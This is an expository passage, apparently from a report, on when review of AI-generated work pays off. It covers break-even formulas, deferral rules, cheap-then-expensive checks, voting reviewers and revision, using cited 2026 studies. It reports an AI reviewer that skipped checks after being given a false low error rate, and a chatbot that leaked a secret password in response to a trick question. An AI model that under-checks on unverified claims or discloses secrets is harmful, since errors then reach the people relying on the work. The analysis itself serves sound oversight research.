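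The formulas also assume that each proposal contains at most one error and that the reviewer always uses the full checking time. If the reviewer instead stops on finding the error, escapes in the example fall as the proposer gets worse, from 0.84% of proposals at a 2% error rate to 0.60% at 30%. This happens because fewer of a worse proposer's proposals pass the full check, and each one that passes has the same 0.85% chance of containing an error.

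### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers in 540 separate sessions. The proposals were short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the AI models' training data was collected, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Each brief was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, another company's figure or two swapped digits.

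The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was better than no check if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts for each number tested. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most productive because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. An exponential curve fitted these results only slightly better than a straight line.

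In the next part, the reviewer chose how much to check after learning the drafter's true error rate. It checked more as the error rate rose, as the model predicts, but it almost never checked only part of a draft. In 96% of the 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above the break-even rate, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in all of them.

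The reviewer followed the arithmetic in its instructions and compared the time a full check takes with the expected time lost without one. It didn't consider a partial check, but that would have saved little time. At a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have reduced the expected time lost to about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check. The experiment couldn't test whether the escape rate stays constant, because no errors escaped a full check of nine lookups.

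The test of over-trust gave the clearest result. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which were wrong, and told it the true error rate in one run and a false rate of 3% in another. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the time values in its instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

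The false rate led the reviewer to check less, but there was no sign that it judged what it saw more leniently. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error, it corrected the figure.

Warning the reviewer made little difference. When Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, the reviewer still missed errors in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo notes a similar result in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), where earlier scores still influenced AI judges told to disregard them. Lijo also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find flaws. An organisation that doubts a stated error rate should probably keep it out of the reviewer's instructions.

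In the same experiment, using the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 as proposer and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 as reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long. The reviewer had no information about Haiku's error rate, so it checked every line of all 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Across the whole experiment, Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which is enough to justify skipping review at these prices.

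That comparison provides little evidence about harder work, where a cheap model would make mistakes for the reviewer to catch. The other results come from one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs stated in its instructions. A reviewer that isn't told the costs might not behave in the same all-or-nothing way. Some planted errors were also easier to spot than others. When the reviewer made at least one lookup, it caught 89% of figures copied from another company, which left a duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of each other kind of error.

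### How review time limits the speedup

The job takes at least as long as the review, however quickly an AI produces the proposal. If doing a task by hand takes H minutes and checking the AI's version takes V, the AI can't make the work more than H/V times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, shows how much difference this makes. OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, counting only the time the model took to produce its work. In the paper itself, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also counted the expert's time. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its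 work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task whenever the model's attempt falls short, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Having an expert review a model's first attempt, and do the task themselves if it fails, is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Letting the model try again after each failure makes the process 1.39 times faster. GPT-4o produced its work 327 times faster than an expert, but experts preferred it so rarely that using it would have slowed them down. Because review takes 109 minutes, a model's work has to be acceptable more than about 28% of the time to save any time.

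Assuming that every failed attempt must be redone from scratch is pessimistic, since some need only a small correction. Lijo therefore recalculated the speedup for repair times ranging from zero to a complete redo, and got values from 1.1 to 3.6. The upper figure would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should come closer to that limit, but even instant, perfect work would be only 3.7 times faster if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing it. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's limit to about 6.8.

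These figures rely on the 109 minutes that graders took the first time they assessed a task, and a supervisor who knows the work might be quicker. The calculation also assumes that the expert never accepts bad work, so it leaves out the cost of errors the expert misses. When other experts examined GPT-5's failures, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

Reviewing work sometimes takes longer than producing it. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes one such case, in which AI models were used to settle a mathematical question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Review took longer mainly because the models' presentation of the argument had gaps and ambiguities. Clearer explanations might have saved more time than faster models. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that even sound work can be slow to check, because the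 reviewer may have to read the original sources or reproduce a result before knowing it is sound.

AI can also lengthen the wait before work begins, even when it shortens the average task. Bartolucci and Vivo consider a team whose tasks take an hour by hand. With AI, most need only a half-hour review, but 15% contain an error that escapes review and adds hours of work later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long task delays everything behind it. If tasks arrive at 60% of the rate the team could handle by hand, the average wait rises from about 50 minutes to 60. The AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive at more than about 76% of that rate.

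## Which proposals to send to review

Deming's all-or-none rule assumes that every part is equally likely to be bad, but an AI system's proposals usually differ in risk. A change to a help page is less likely to contain a serious mistake than a change to a tax calculation, and a mistake there does less damage. An organisation that can tell such proposals apart can apply the break-even rule to each one. If q(x) is the chance that proposal x is bad, reviewing it is worthwhile when

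q(x) × d(L − R) > c + (1 − q(x)) × fF

or, equivalently, when q(x) is above q*. The costs vary between proposals too, so each proposal can have its own q*.

Reviewing only some proposals can save money even when reviewing all of them would lose money. The better of the billing firm's two agents is wrong 0.5% of the time, and reviewing all its changes raises the cost per change from $10 to $17.35. Suppose a tenth of the changes affect payment calculations and are wrong 4.1% of the time, while the rest are wrong only 0.1% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but reviewing just the risky tenth lowers the cost to $5.23 per change.

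### Chow's rule and calibrated risk estimates

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces this approach to the "reject option" that C. K. Chow introduced in 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier "rejects" a case, handing it to someone else instead of deciding it, when its confidence in its own answer is too low. If the reviewer never makes mistakes and repairs cost nothing, the classifier should hand over a case when q(x) is above c/L.

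Yu and colleagues tested the rule on a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to estimate whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assumed that missing a hot day costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" verdict therefore needs review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "hot" verdict only if the chance is above 33%.

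The table gives the average cost per day on 1,208 test days with a perfect reviewer, counting one review as 1.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every verdict | 0% | 2.6 |
| Make the classifier quicker to call a day hot | 0% | 0.60 |
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.42 |
| Separate risk model | 44% | 0.57 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.00 |

Most of the saving came from making the classifier more cautious, which didn't require a reviewer. A firm should therefore compare review with its proposer working alone at its best settings. Otherwise, it will credit the reviewer with savings it could have achieved by changing those settings.

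The rule needs *calibrated* risk estimates, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the proposals with an estimated risk of 2% turn out to be bad. Ranking the proposals correctly isn't enough. Suppose a model ranks the billing changes perfectly but estimates each one's risk at half its true value. The firm would then accept every change with a true risk between 0.98% and 1.96% without review, although all of these are worth reviewing.

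The separate risk model in the table shows the difference between ranking and calibration. It predicted the classifier's errors from six groups of signals, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day's data were. It ranked the days slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but cost more because it sent too many days to review. The most important threshold was 1%, and the model had learned from only about 100 errors, which is little evidence for estimating such small risks.

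When Yu and colleagues used a deliberately overconfident classifier instead, Chow's rule cost 1.48 per day and the risk model cut this to 0.57. Across 12 ordinary classifiers, the risk model and a simpler method that only recalibrated the classifier's confidence each beat Chow's rule on six, so the risk model's extra signals seem to have added little.

Risk estimates also become unreliable when the proposer moves to unfamiliar work. At ten other river stations, the classifier was wrong between 34% and 83% of the time. A test for unfamiliar data flagged every day's data at every station, so the system sent everything to review. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. A firm that gives its coding agent a new kind of task should probably send all of that work to review until it has enough results to estimate the risks again.

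### Sending cases to an imperfect reviewer

Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on those cases. The classifier was right on about 93% of the cases that their risk model sent to review. This figure is high because the model treated even a "safe" verdict with a 2% chance of being wrong as worth checking. In simulations, a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, and one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

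The 93% figure is the break-even point for accuracy, and the break-even point for cost can be much lower. A reviewer who was right 70% of the time lowered accuracy to 84.2%, even when the system allowed for the reviewer's mistakes and sent fewer cases. But the cost was 1.56 per day, compared with 2.6 for acting on every verdict, because the reviewer caught many of the hot days that the classifier had missed, and most of the reviewer's own mistakes were false alarms, which cost little. Ignoring the reviewer's mistakes when choosing cases raised the cost to 1.99. Both versions cost more than using the more cautious classifier without a reviewer, which cost 0.60.

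When missing a hot day cost only five times as much as a review, selective review with a perfect reviewer cost slightly more than no review (0.275 per day versus 0.268). This small loss must come from errors in the risk estimates, because with accurate estimates the rule selects only cases where review is worth its cost and so can't raise the average cost. When a missed hot day cost ten times as much as a review, selective review was 19% cheaper than no review.

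These reviewers were simulated, and were as likely to make a mistake on one case as on another. Real reviewers may do worse on the cases a risk model selects, since cases that are hard for the proposer may also be hard for them. The d in the rule should therefore be the detection rate on the proposals the firm sends to review.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A firm can also use one reviewer to decide which proposals to send to a second. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems that use a cheap check, such as a score from a small AI model, to decide whether to accept a proposal, reject it or send it to an expensive check. They assume the expensive check is always correct.

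The best decision depends on the cost of each option. Accepting a proposal unread costs q(x)L on average. Rejecting it costs R if it is bad and F if it is good, and sending it on costs c, plus R if it is bad. Comparing these costs gives two thresholds:

- accept if q(x) < c/(L − R)
- reject if q(x) > 1 − c/F

Proposals whose risk falls between the two thresholds go to the expensive check. If the billing firm's expensive check is an engineer who charges $20 per change and never makes mistakes, the firm should accept changes with a risk below 1.05%, reject those above 80% and send the rest to the engineer. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some pair of thresholds is always optimal if the cheap check is calibrated.

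The cheap check also has to be *sharp*, meaning it often gives scores near 0 or 1. A check that gave every billing change a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated for the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, but it would send every change to the engineer.

Since real checks may not be calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The firm chooses a limit α on the share of bad proposals that the cheap check accepts by itself, and a limit β on the share of good ones that it rejects by itself. Because the expensive check makes no mistakes, α limits the whole review layer's 1 − d, and β limits its f.

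When the expensive check finds a bad proposal, the algorithm adjusts the acceptance threshold. It raises the threshold if the proposal's score had met it and lowers it slightly if not. With α at 10%, the upward step is nine times the downward one, so the threshold settles where about one bad proposal in ten meets it. The algorithm uses good proposals to adjust the rejection threshold in the same way. It also sends a random selection of the cases it could have decided from the score alone to the expensive check, because its mistakes on them would otherwise go undetected. It gives these results extra weight because they are rare.

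The guarantee holds for any stream of proposals and any cheap check, however bad. The firm chooses a confidence level, and with that probability both error rates stay within their limits plus a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The margin can be large. At 95% confidence, if the firm randomly checks one in ten confident cases, one part of the margin alone is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 bad proposals and 3 points after 100,000. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have to make two million proposals to produce 100,000 bad ones. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their 15% targets, so the method can do much better than its guarantee.

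The savings depended on how decisive the cheap check was. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the expensive check solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 expensive checks per puzzle, while using only the cheap check solved 33.6%. With both limits at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 expensive checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. On the hardest set of mathematics problems, where the cheap check was less decisive, the algorithm cut expensive checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

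*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a pool of cheap checkers. The algorithm picks one checker for each answer and gradually shifts towards those that agree with the expensive check at low cost. It has similar guarantees on both error types, and its average performance approaches that of the best single checker in the pool over time.

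They tested it with two small AI models that cost 10% and 20% as much as the expensive check, and set both error limits at 20%. The table compares the pool with the earlier method using either model alone. Costs are per answer, in units of one expensive check.

| Task | Bad answers accepted, one checker | Bad answers accepted, pool | Cost, cheaper single checker | Cost, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
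| Mathematics | 58% or 77% | 16% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 56% or 84% | 18% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Trivia | 33% or 40% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 26% or 48% | 14% | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The pool cost 63% to 74% less than running the expensive check on every answer, but only 2% to 10% less than the cheaper single checker. Its main advantage was staying within the limit on accepted errors, which the single-checker method exceeded on all four tasks. This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee, because the margin was still wide with at most 3,000 answers per test.

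It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having two checkers, because the new method also took into account whether the proposer's other answers to the same question agreed with the one under review. That comparison probably helped in mathematics, where the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83.

Both guarantees are only as reliable as the expensive check. For mathematics and trivia, Hajihashemi and Shen used GPT-4o as that check, so a wrong answer that GPT-4o approved counted as correct. The guarantees also apply only to the average over all proposals, so a firm could meet its 10% limit overall while accepting most of the bad changes in one part of its code.

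### When reviewers run short of time

The rule may select more proposals than the reviewers can handle. Yu and colleagues prove that a firm with time for a fixed number of reviews should choose the proposals with the largest expected savings, and stop early if no remaining review is expected to save money. Reviewing a less risky proposal can save more if the possible loss is larger. With the billing reviewer, checking a change with a 2% risk of a $20,000 loss saves about $304 on average, while checking one with a 10% risk of a $500 loss saves $18.

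Another approach, used by Bartolucci and Vivo, is to price each minute of reviewer time at the cost of the extra waiting it causes. This price rises roughly with the inverse square of the reviewers' spare capacity, so it at least quadruples when they go from 80% to 90% busy. A higher price makes reviews shorter and rarer, which shortens the queue until the price and the queue balance.

In the paper's example of a riskier mix of drafts, the price of reviewer time triples and the average wait more than doubles. Reviewers then stop checking a draft when the chance that it still contains an error falls to 33%. This is the best use of the time available, but it also shows how valuable more reviewers would be. A firm can compare the price of reviewer time with what it would pay to hire them.

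In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that the number of submissions times the review time each needs can't exceed the reviewer time available. When submissions exceed this capacity, some go unread or all get less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

Harmful approvals can rise even when the error rate falls, if the number of proposals grows faster. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5.

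The billing firm would see the same increase if its weaker agent went from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 and its error rate fell from 5% to 2.5%. With every change reviewed, the number of escaped errors would rise from 10 to 15. If the firm could still review only 1,000 changes and chose them at random, 55 errors would escape. If it chose them with a risk model and they included 60 of the 75 bad changes, 27 errors would escape, which is still 12 more than if every change were reviewed.

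The firm can still benefit overall when more errors escape, because it also gets about three times as many good changes. Naito is concerned with patents, court filings and peer review, where the harm falls on other people and the total number of serious failures matters most. Hiring more reviewers in these fields may only delay the problem. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

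Naito would instead limit what enters the queue, using features that a computer can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. Naito argues that judging the content of submissions at this stage either relies on an AI that can be wrong or takes up the reviewers' time. Two-stage checking partly answers this objection, because the cheap check can be wrong if the firm runs enough expensive checks to know how often.

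### Cases the AI doesn't flag

A risk model or cheap check can rate a bad proposal as low-risk when the information it uses doesn't reveal the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates this problem for the US food-assistance programme. The simulated AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Missed errors could cost states money, because from October 2027 those with a payment-error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start at or above that rate.

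If reviewers check only the AI's flags, 19 of the 27 jurisdictions get below 6%. If they then work through the unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rates as riskiest, that number rises to 26. California can get below 6% quickly with flags alone, but Massachusetts is still above 6% after reviewers have fixed every error the AI can detect.

Ordinary review without flags gets 25 jurisdictions below 6% but typically costs about seven times as much as the combination. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, while searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten and corrects the errors there only half the time. Flags therefore make review much cheaper, but ordinary review finds errors that flags can't.

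A flagged case can also contain other errors. In the main simulation, reviewers check only the flag. When they also search the unflagged parts of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions get below 6%, though usually at a higher cost.

No real AI read case files for this study, and the results for flags alone depend heavily on what the AI can detect. If it can find only policy, data-entry and calculation errors, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target falls from 19 to 14. When unflagged cases also get ordinary review, the same limit lowers the number only from 26 to 25.

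### What to automate and what to tell people

A flag saves time by showing the reviewer where to look, but seeing the AI's opinion can make people look less carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured both effects in an online experiment. About 1,500 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o. They could also search the web. They made the final decision themselves, so their role was broader than approving or rejecting the AI's answer.

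The economists' method needs only one curve, V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. The AI's own answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone when its chance of being right is higher than V(x).

In the experiment, people did better than the AI only when the AI's estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69. At an estimate of 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time.

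The economists then tested five policies on new participants. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No individual estimate | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three risk levels | 72.5% |
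| People decide everything | No individual estimate | 68.9% |

When people decided every case, showing them the AI's estimate raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and three broad levels worked as well as exact numbers. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference, because those estimates were all close to 0.5 and contained little information.

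People spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on accuracy. Their overconfidence in their own judgement was a larger problem. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Professional reviewers may behave differently, since earlier research on radiologists found that they trusted the AI too little and found no sign of overconfidence.

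Better models leave fewer decisions for people to make. The economists combined the same curve with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and predicted that people should decide 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Sol with web access was right 86.4% of the time by itself, and accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every statement with its help. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the economists checked came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

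Having people check the uncertain statements would raise Sol's accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. People would have to check about 35 statements for each extra correct answer with Sol, compared with 20 with GPT-4o. At about 45 seconds per statement, each extra correct answer with Sol would take 26 minutes, so checking would be worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 26 minutes of someone's time.

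## What happens after a rejection

Rejecting a bad proposal prevents a loss only if something better takes its place. The organisation can discard the proposal, ask the proposer for a new draft, send the old draft back for revision, or escalate the case to someone more reliable. This choice determines the repair cost R and the false-rejection cost F in the break-even formula.

The billing firm's AI reviewer costs $5 per change, catches 80% of bad changes and rejects 10% of good ones. It rejects 13.5% of all changes from the agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The table shows what the firm pays per change depending on what it does after a rejection. As before, abandoning a change costs $300, and an engineer who never makes mistakes charges $20 to check one. A new draft from the agent costs $10.

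| After a rejection | Cost per change |
|---|---|
| Implement the change anyway | $105.00 |
| Discard the change | $65.50 |
| Treat every objection as valid and rework the change | $38.50 |
| Have the engineer check the change, and repair it only if it is bad | $31.70 |
| Have the agent write new drafts until the reviewer approves one | $30.46 |

Without review, each change costs the firm $100. The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, but using it can lose the firm $5 per change or save it almost $70.

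### Drafting again until the reviewer approves

Each draft has a q(1 − d) chance of being bad and approved, and a (1 − q)(1 − f) chance of being good and approved. If the agent keeps drafting until the reviewer approves something, the share of accepted proposals that are bad is therefore

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

The denominator is the chance that the reviewer approves a given draft. The expected number of drafts is 1 divided by that chance. For the billing firm, the chance is 86.5%, so about 1.2% of accepted changes are bad, and an accepted change takes 1.16 drafts on average.

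Redrafting lets slightly more errors through than having engineers rework the rejected changes (1.16% instead of 1%), because the same imperfect reviewer checks the replacements. But it cuts the cost of a false rejection from $100 to about $40, more than half of which is the risk that the replacement will be bad. This can change whether review is worthwhile. With the better agent, which is wrong 0.5% of the time, the reviewer lost the firm $7.35 per change when engineers handled the rejections. With redrafting, the total cost is $8.96 per change, about a dollar less than with no review.

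*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) uses the same reasoning to compare AI reviewers. It defines a reviewer's gain as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the proposer's accuracy without review. In the billing example, this is 98.8% minus 95%, or 3.8 percentage points. The paper tests this measure on 144 pairs of proposer and reviewer models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The measure predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because it assumes unlimited attempts.

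The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the billing agent always fails on 5% of tasks and never fails on the rest. The reviewer approves a bad draft 20% of the time, so each task the agent always fails will take five drafts on average to be approved. All of these tasks eventually become escaped errors, leaving the firm with the same 5% error rate as without review. The first round of reviews would not reveal this problem, because 98.8% of the approved drafts would still be good.

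Limiting the number of drafts reduces the damage. On tasks the agent can't do, 20% of errors escape review if the firm allows one draft, 36% if it allows two and 49% if it allows three. The firm should therefore escalate a task after a few rejections, since repeated failure is evidence that the task is too hard for the agent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in programming tasks. They used a short set of automated tests as the reviewer and a longer set to check which approved programs worked. A correct program had a value of 1, a wrong one that passed the short tests had a penalty between 0 and 8, and no program had a value of 0. When mistakes were penalized, the best limit was often below ten attempts, even with free drafts, and for some weak models it was zero. The problems that needed many attempts were usually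 the hard ones, where a program that finally passed was more likely to be wrong.

Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. As a result, some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, however many drafts they wrote. The models are old, but the same limit applies to any proposer whose approved work is less reliable than a better proposer's unreviewed work.

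### Repeated checking with regeneration

An organisation can let fewer errors through by having several reviewers check each draft. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a system in which n AI reviewers vote on a draft and the proposer starts again unless at least k approve. The reviewers are copies of one model whose answers vary at random.

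If the votes are independent, the chances that a good draft and a bad draft pass are

P(good) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − f)^i f^(n − i)

P(bad) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − d)^i d^(n − i)

where the sums run from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers from n. The chance that any one draft passes is

A = q × P(bad) + (1 − q) × P(good)

The share of accepted proposals that are bad is q × P(bad)/A. If each draft costs g, the average cost per accepted proposal is (g + nc)/A.

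To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol calculate the cost and safety of many combinations and drop any that another combination beats on both. The organisation then takes the cheapest remaining combination that meets its safety target.

The main trial used one algebra problem. GPT-4o-mini almost always solved it at first, but after a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, the model's reply was wrong 62% of the time. The reviewers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence couldn't sway them. They approved 20.6% of wrong answers and 72.9% of correct ones, and each check cost 29% as much as a draft. With these rates, the formulas give the following results for some possible rules.

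| Approvals required | Accepted answers that are wrong | Cost, in drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 62% | 1.0 |
| 1 of 1 | 31.6% | 3.2 |
| 2 of 3 | 17.9% | 5.0 |
| 3 of 6 | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 10.5% | 6.7 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 |

In the trial, the model wrote 2,405 drafts before the reviewers accepted 1,000, and 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. The formulas had predicted 15.5%, and a second method, which allows for some wrong answers being more likely to be approved than others, had predicted 17.2%. Each accepted answer cost as much as 6.61 drafts.

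The paper describes the rule as four approvals out of six, but its results match three out of six. In Watts and Sokol's 2024 version, k was the number of disapprovals needed to reject a draft, so three approvals were enough, which probably explains the discrepancy. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a real four-of-six rule should let through only about a quarter as many errors.

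The second method matters more when the target is very low. The basic formulas treat every wrong answer as equally likely to pass. Suppose each reviewer approves four-fifths of wrong answers 10% of the time and the other fifth 60% of the time. The average is still 20%, but if three reviewers must all approve, 4.4% of wrong answers pass, compared with 0.8% if all were equally easy to catch. Almost all of those that pass come from the fifth that is harder to catch, so adding another reviewer removes only about 40% of them, rather than the 80% predicted by the basic formula.

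Watts and Sokol allowed for this by measuring how often reviewers approved each sampled answer. This raised the estimated cost of cutting the failure rate tenfold from 3.84 to 9.91 times the cost of an unchecked draft. Each further tenfold cut adds the same cost, so they estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked draft.

No experiment has come close to testing that figure. The trial observed a failure rate of 15.6%, and confirming a rate of one in a trillion would take about three trillion accepted answers without a failure. The estimate also relies on a sample of 100 answers, which would probably not include a mistake that the model makes once in 10,000 drafts. If reviewers approved that mistake as often as a correct answer, the failure rate would stay above one in 10,000 no matter how many reviewers voted.

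Watts and Sokol prove that failures keep falling exponentially as cost rises if the answer reviewers approve most often is a good one. If it is a bad one, stricter voting eventually selects it almost every time. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can rule this out when the number of possible answers is enormous.

The second trial used a customer-service chatbot that revealed a secret password in 22% of its replies to a particular trick question. With review, 3.2% of accepted replies revealed it, between the two predictions of 2.2% and 4.2%. This trial dates from the 2024 version and used GPT-3.5 models. Those models and GPT-4o-mini were old by 2026, so the measured rates may not apply to current models. The two trials support using the formulas to predict failures on a task where an organisation has already measured its reviewers, but they don't show how well the system would work on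 varied tasks.

### Revising the rejected draft

A reviewer can also explain what is wrong and let the proposer fix it. This preserves the good parts of a draft, but only works if the explanation is right and the proposer can use it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked what every rejection achieved.

The proposer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three AI reviewers then judged the answers: the proposer itself, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, the proposer received the critique and revised its answer once.

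| | No review | Same model | Another family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (d) | – | 85% | 56% | 4% |
| Correct answers rejected (f) | – | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The weak reviewer doubled the computing required without changing any answers. The reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 points. Self-review caught the most errors, but its 6-point gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. The difference in final accuracy between self-review and the reviewer from another family wasn't statistically significant either.

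Tanveer sorted the rejections by their effect on the answer. A *miscorrection* replaces one wrong answer with another.

| Result of the rejection | Same model | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| Repair: wrong to correct | 9 (15%) | 12 (43%) |
| Damage: correct to wrong | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| No change, answer wrong | 9 (15%) | 3 (11%) |
| No change, answer correct | 15 (25%) | 1 (4%) |
| Miscorrection | 23 (39%) | 12 (43%) |
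| **Total** | **59** | **28** |

Only repairs and damage affect accuracy, so the gain from revision is

qd × (share of caught errors repaired) − (1 − q)f × (share of false rejections that cause damage)

Self-review caught 41 of the 48 wrong answers, but revision repaired only nine of them. The other reviewer caught 27, and revision repaired 12.

Self-review did little damage only because the proposer usually ignored the reviewer's mistaken objections. The reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The proposer kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones. In one case, the reviewer cited an irrelevant theorem about circles, and the proposer changed its answer from 17, which was correct, to 7. If the proposer had accepted all 18 objections and ended up wrong each time, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the level without review. The same reviewer could therefore become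 harmful if a firm switched to a proposer that accepts objections more readily.

Tanveer concludes that it matters more for a reviewer's rejections to be right than for it to catch many errors. That fits when rejected answers are revised, but the results suggest a different choice if they go to an expert who always solves the problem. Self-review would then raise accuracy to 93%, compared with 79% for the other reviewer, but the expert would handle 59 problems instead of 28. Self-review would therefore be the better choice if a wrong answer cost more than about 2.2 times as much as the expert's work on one problem.

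The experiment has other limitations. A usage limit cut off 16% of the reviews from the other model family, and Tanveer counted these as approvals, so the reviewer's true detection rate may be above 56%. The reviewers differed in both ability and model family, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The weak model's behaviour also depended on its instructions, and it had mostly returned empty text when given a longer prompt.

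### How often revision makes things worse

Tanveer cites a larger study for the claim that revisions are wrong 53% to 94% of the time after a model flags an error. That study, *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), tested five models on mathematics and science questions. In some tests a model reviewed and revised its own answer, and in others three copies of a model debated for five rounds. The range covers 14 combinations of model, test and method.

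However, the study counts an error as "detected" whenever the answer changes, even if no one flagged a mistake. The range is therefore the share of changed answers that were wrong afterwards, and it excludes objections that did not change the answer.

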